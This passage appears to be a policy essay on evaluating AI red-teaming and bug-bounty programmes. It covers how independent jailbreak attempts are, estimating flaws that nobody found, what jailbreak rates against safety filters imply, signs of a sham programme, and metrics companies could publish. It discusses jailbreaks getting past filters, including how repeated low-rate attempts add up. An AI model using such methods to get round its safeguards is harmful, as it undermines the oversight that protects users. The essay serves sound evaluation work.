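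The rule requires attempts to be independent, but attempts on a model rarely are, because testers usually think of a method and then try many small variations of it. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten methods with 30 variations each, and the filter catches either every variation of a method or none. The company then has ten independent results, not 300. Ten failures only put the share of successful methods below about 26%.

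Attackers do not choose their methods at random, so hours of skilled work are a better guide to their difficulty than the number of flaws found per attempt, especially now that software can make thousands of attempts overnight. In the tests of Anthropic's earlier filter, testers found about one serious flaw for every 53,000 attempts. Four of those flaws got the system to answer every question, and the testers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

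Attackers can also keep trying a method that rarely works. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, puts the reported method's success rate against Claude Fable 5's repaired filter below 1%. At 1%, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the company noticed the blocked requests first.

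### Estimating the flaws nobody found

With two teams, a company can estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws in the assistant, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. In general, the estimated total is the two teams' counts multiplied together and divided by the number of flaws on both lists (12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20). The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so they missed about four.

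The teams have found 16 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four probably remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate is reliable only if the teams work separately, test the same version, and agree on when two reports describe the same flaw. Every flaw must also be about equally easy to find, which is usually false. Both teams will find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the assistant seems safer than it is. If it also has ten subtle flaws that neither team could find, the estimate will not count them.

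Two teams with different skills cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If web specialists and chemists each find ten flaws and share one, the formula gives 100, but the overlap is small mostly because the teams work on different subjects. Luck also matters when the numbers are this small. With four shared flaws instead of six, the estimate would be 30.

The method suits security vulnerabilities better than jailbreaks, because jailbreaks have many variations that the company would first have to group by the fix they need. In both cases, the company should treat the result as a minimum, and a result of at least four more flaws is a good reason to pay for a third team.

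### What NIST's proof means for one-off tests

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom makes it provable, but the larger set still leaves other true statements unprovable. The June 2026 proof from NIST applies this kind of reasoning to AI.

Similarly, each time the example company repairs its system to block a jailbreak, the result is a new system that can have a weakness the old tests did not cover. The proof therefore gives officials a principled reason to distrust a certificate that declares an AI system permanently secure.

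Testing remains worthwhile despite proof that weaknesses will always exist, because companies have to test to learn how hard those weaknesses are to find. A weakness that takes an expert 2,000 hours to find is much less urgent than one a teenager can find in an afternoon.

Each result should carry a date and a model version, and should lapse when the company changes the model or its filter. The company could also spread its spending on testing over time. Instead of hiring two chemists for 15 days each before launch, it could hire each of them for six days before launch and three days in each of the next three quarters. The total is the same, and the later tests can cover methods discovered after launch.

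### Signs of a program kept for show

A weak programme can still produce a large number of valid findings. If a company announces 300 and 290 of them concern minor website settings, its testers are probably avoiding the model or the rules are keeping them away from it. The scope statement usually shows which. A large maximum reward can also mislead, since a company can advertise $100,000 for years without paying more than $2,000.

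Silence from testers is harder to interpret. Anthropic bans testers from discussing even repaired jailbreaks, which falls well short of the default disclosure that Cohen and Sherrets want. But its researchers published the number of serious flaws, the hours of testing and the experts' success against Anthropic's filter, so the ban alone does not make the programme a sham. A company that silences its testers and also publishes nothing deserves much more suspicion.

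Flaws can stay unrepaired under the label "known issue". Microsoft may refuse a reward for a type of flaw while it investigates a broader remedy. Anthropic warned in its May 2026 policy that it would probably close reports about one group of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates while it worked on a single repair for all of them. Both rules can be sensible, because one good repair may replace 20 small ones. But if the repair never arrives, the company can use the rule to avoid hearing about flaws it hasn't fixed. Each exclusion of this kind should have a published end date, perhaps six months away.

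### Figures that companies could publish

Anthropic (2026) already publishes a dashboard showing how many possible vulnerabilities Claude has found in other people's open-source software and what share outside security firms have confirmed. The dashboard includes a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in early November and keeps withdrawn entries visible. Each entry begins as a hash and a date, which commit the company to a finding without revealing it. Anthropic adds the status and severity once the software's maintainers have the report, and the details when the disclosure period ends.

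An agency could ask AI companies to keep a similar ledger of flaws in their own products, which would prevent a company from quietly dropping an embarrassing report after recording it. An entry for a jailbreak would never need to include the jailbreak's wording.

The agency could also ask for the yearly figures below, with security vulnerabilities and weak safeguards counted separately.

| Figure | What readers could learn | How a company could distort it |
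|---|---|---|
| Valid reports and distinct flaws at each rank | Whether testers find serious problems | Counting variations of one flaw separately |
| Active testers, hours and attempts at each level of access | How much weight a clean result can bear | Counting people who signed up and did nothing |
| Median repair time, and flaws open past their deadline | Whether reports lead to repairs | Closing cases as known issues |
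| Attack success and ordinary refusals, before and after repair | Whether the repair works and what it costs users | Retesting only the original wording |
| Median and largest rewards paid | What testers can expect to earn | Advertising only the maximum |
| Requests to publish, and refusals | Whether testers can speak freely | Using agreements that discourage people from asking |
| Serious flaws first discovered through an attack or by the press | What the program missed | Not investigating incidents |

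The last figure is the most valuable and the one companies will least want to publish. A programme is useful if outside testers reported seven of the nine serious flaws a company learned of in a year. If attackers exposed seven instead, the company needs better testers, a wider scope or higher rewards, however many reports it handled.

Agencies should collect these figures for a year or two before setting any targets. Companies will report trivial findings if they must reach a minimum of 50, or reject valid reports if they must stay below ten. Before setting targets, an agency could pick 20 closed cases at random from each company and ask the people who reported them whether the published account is true.
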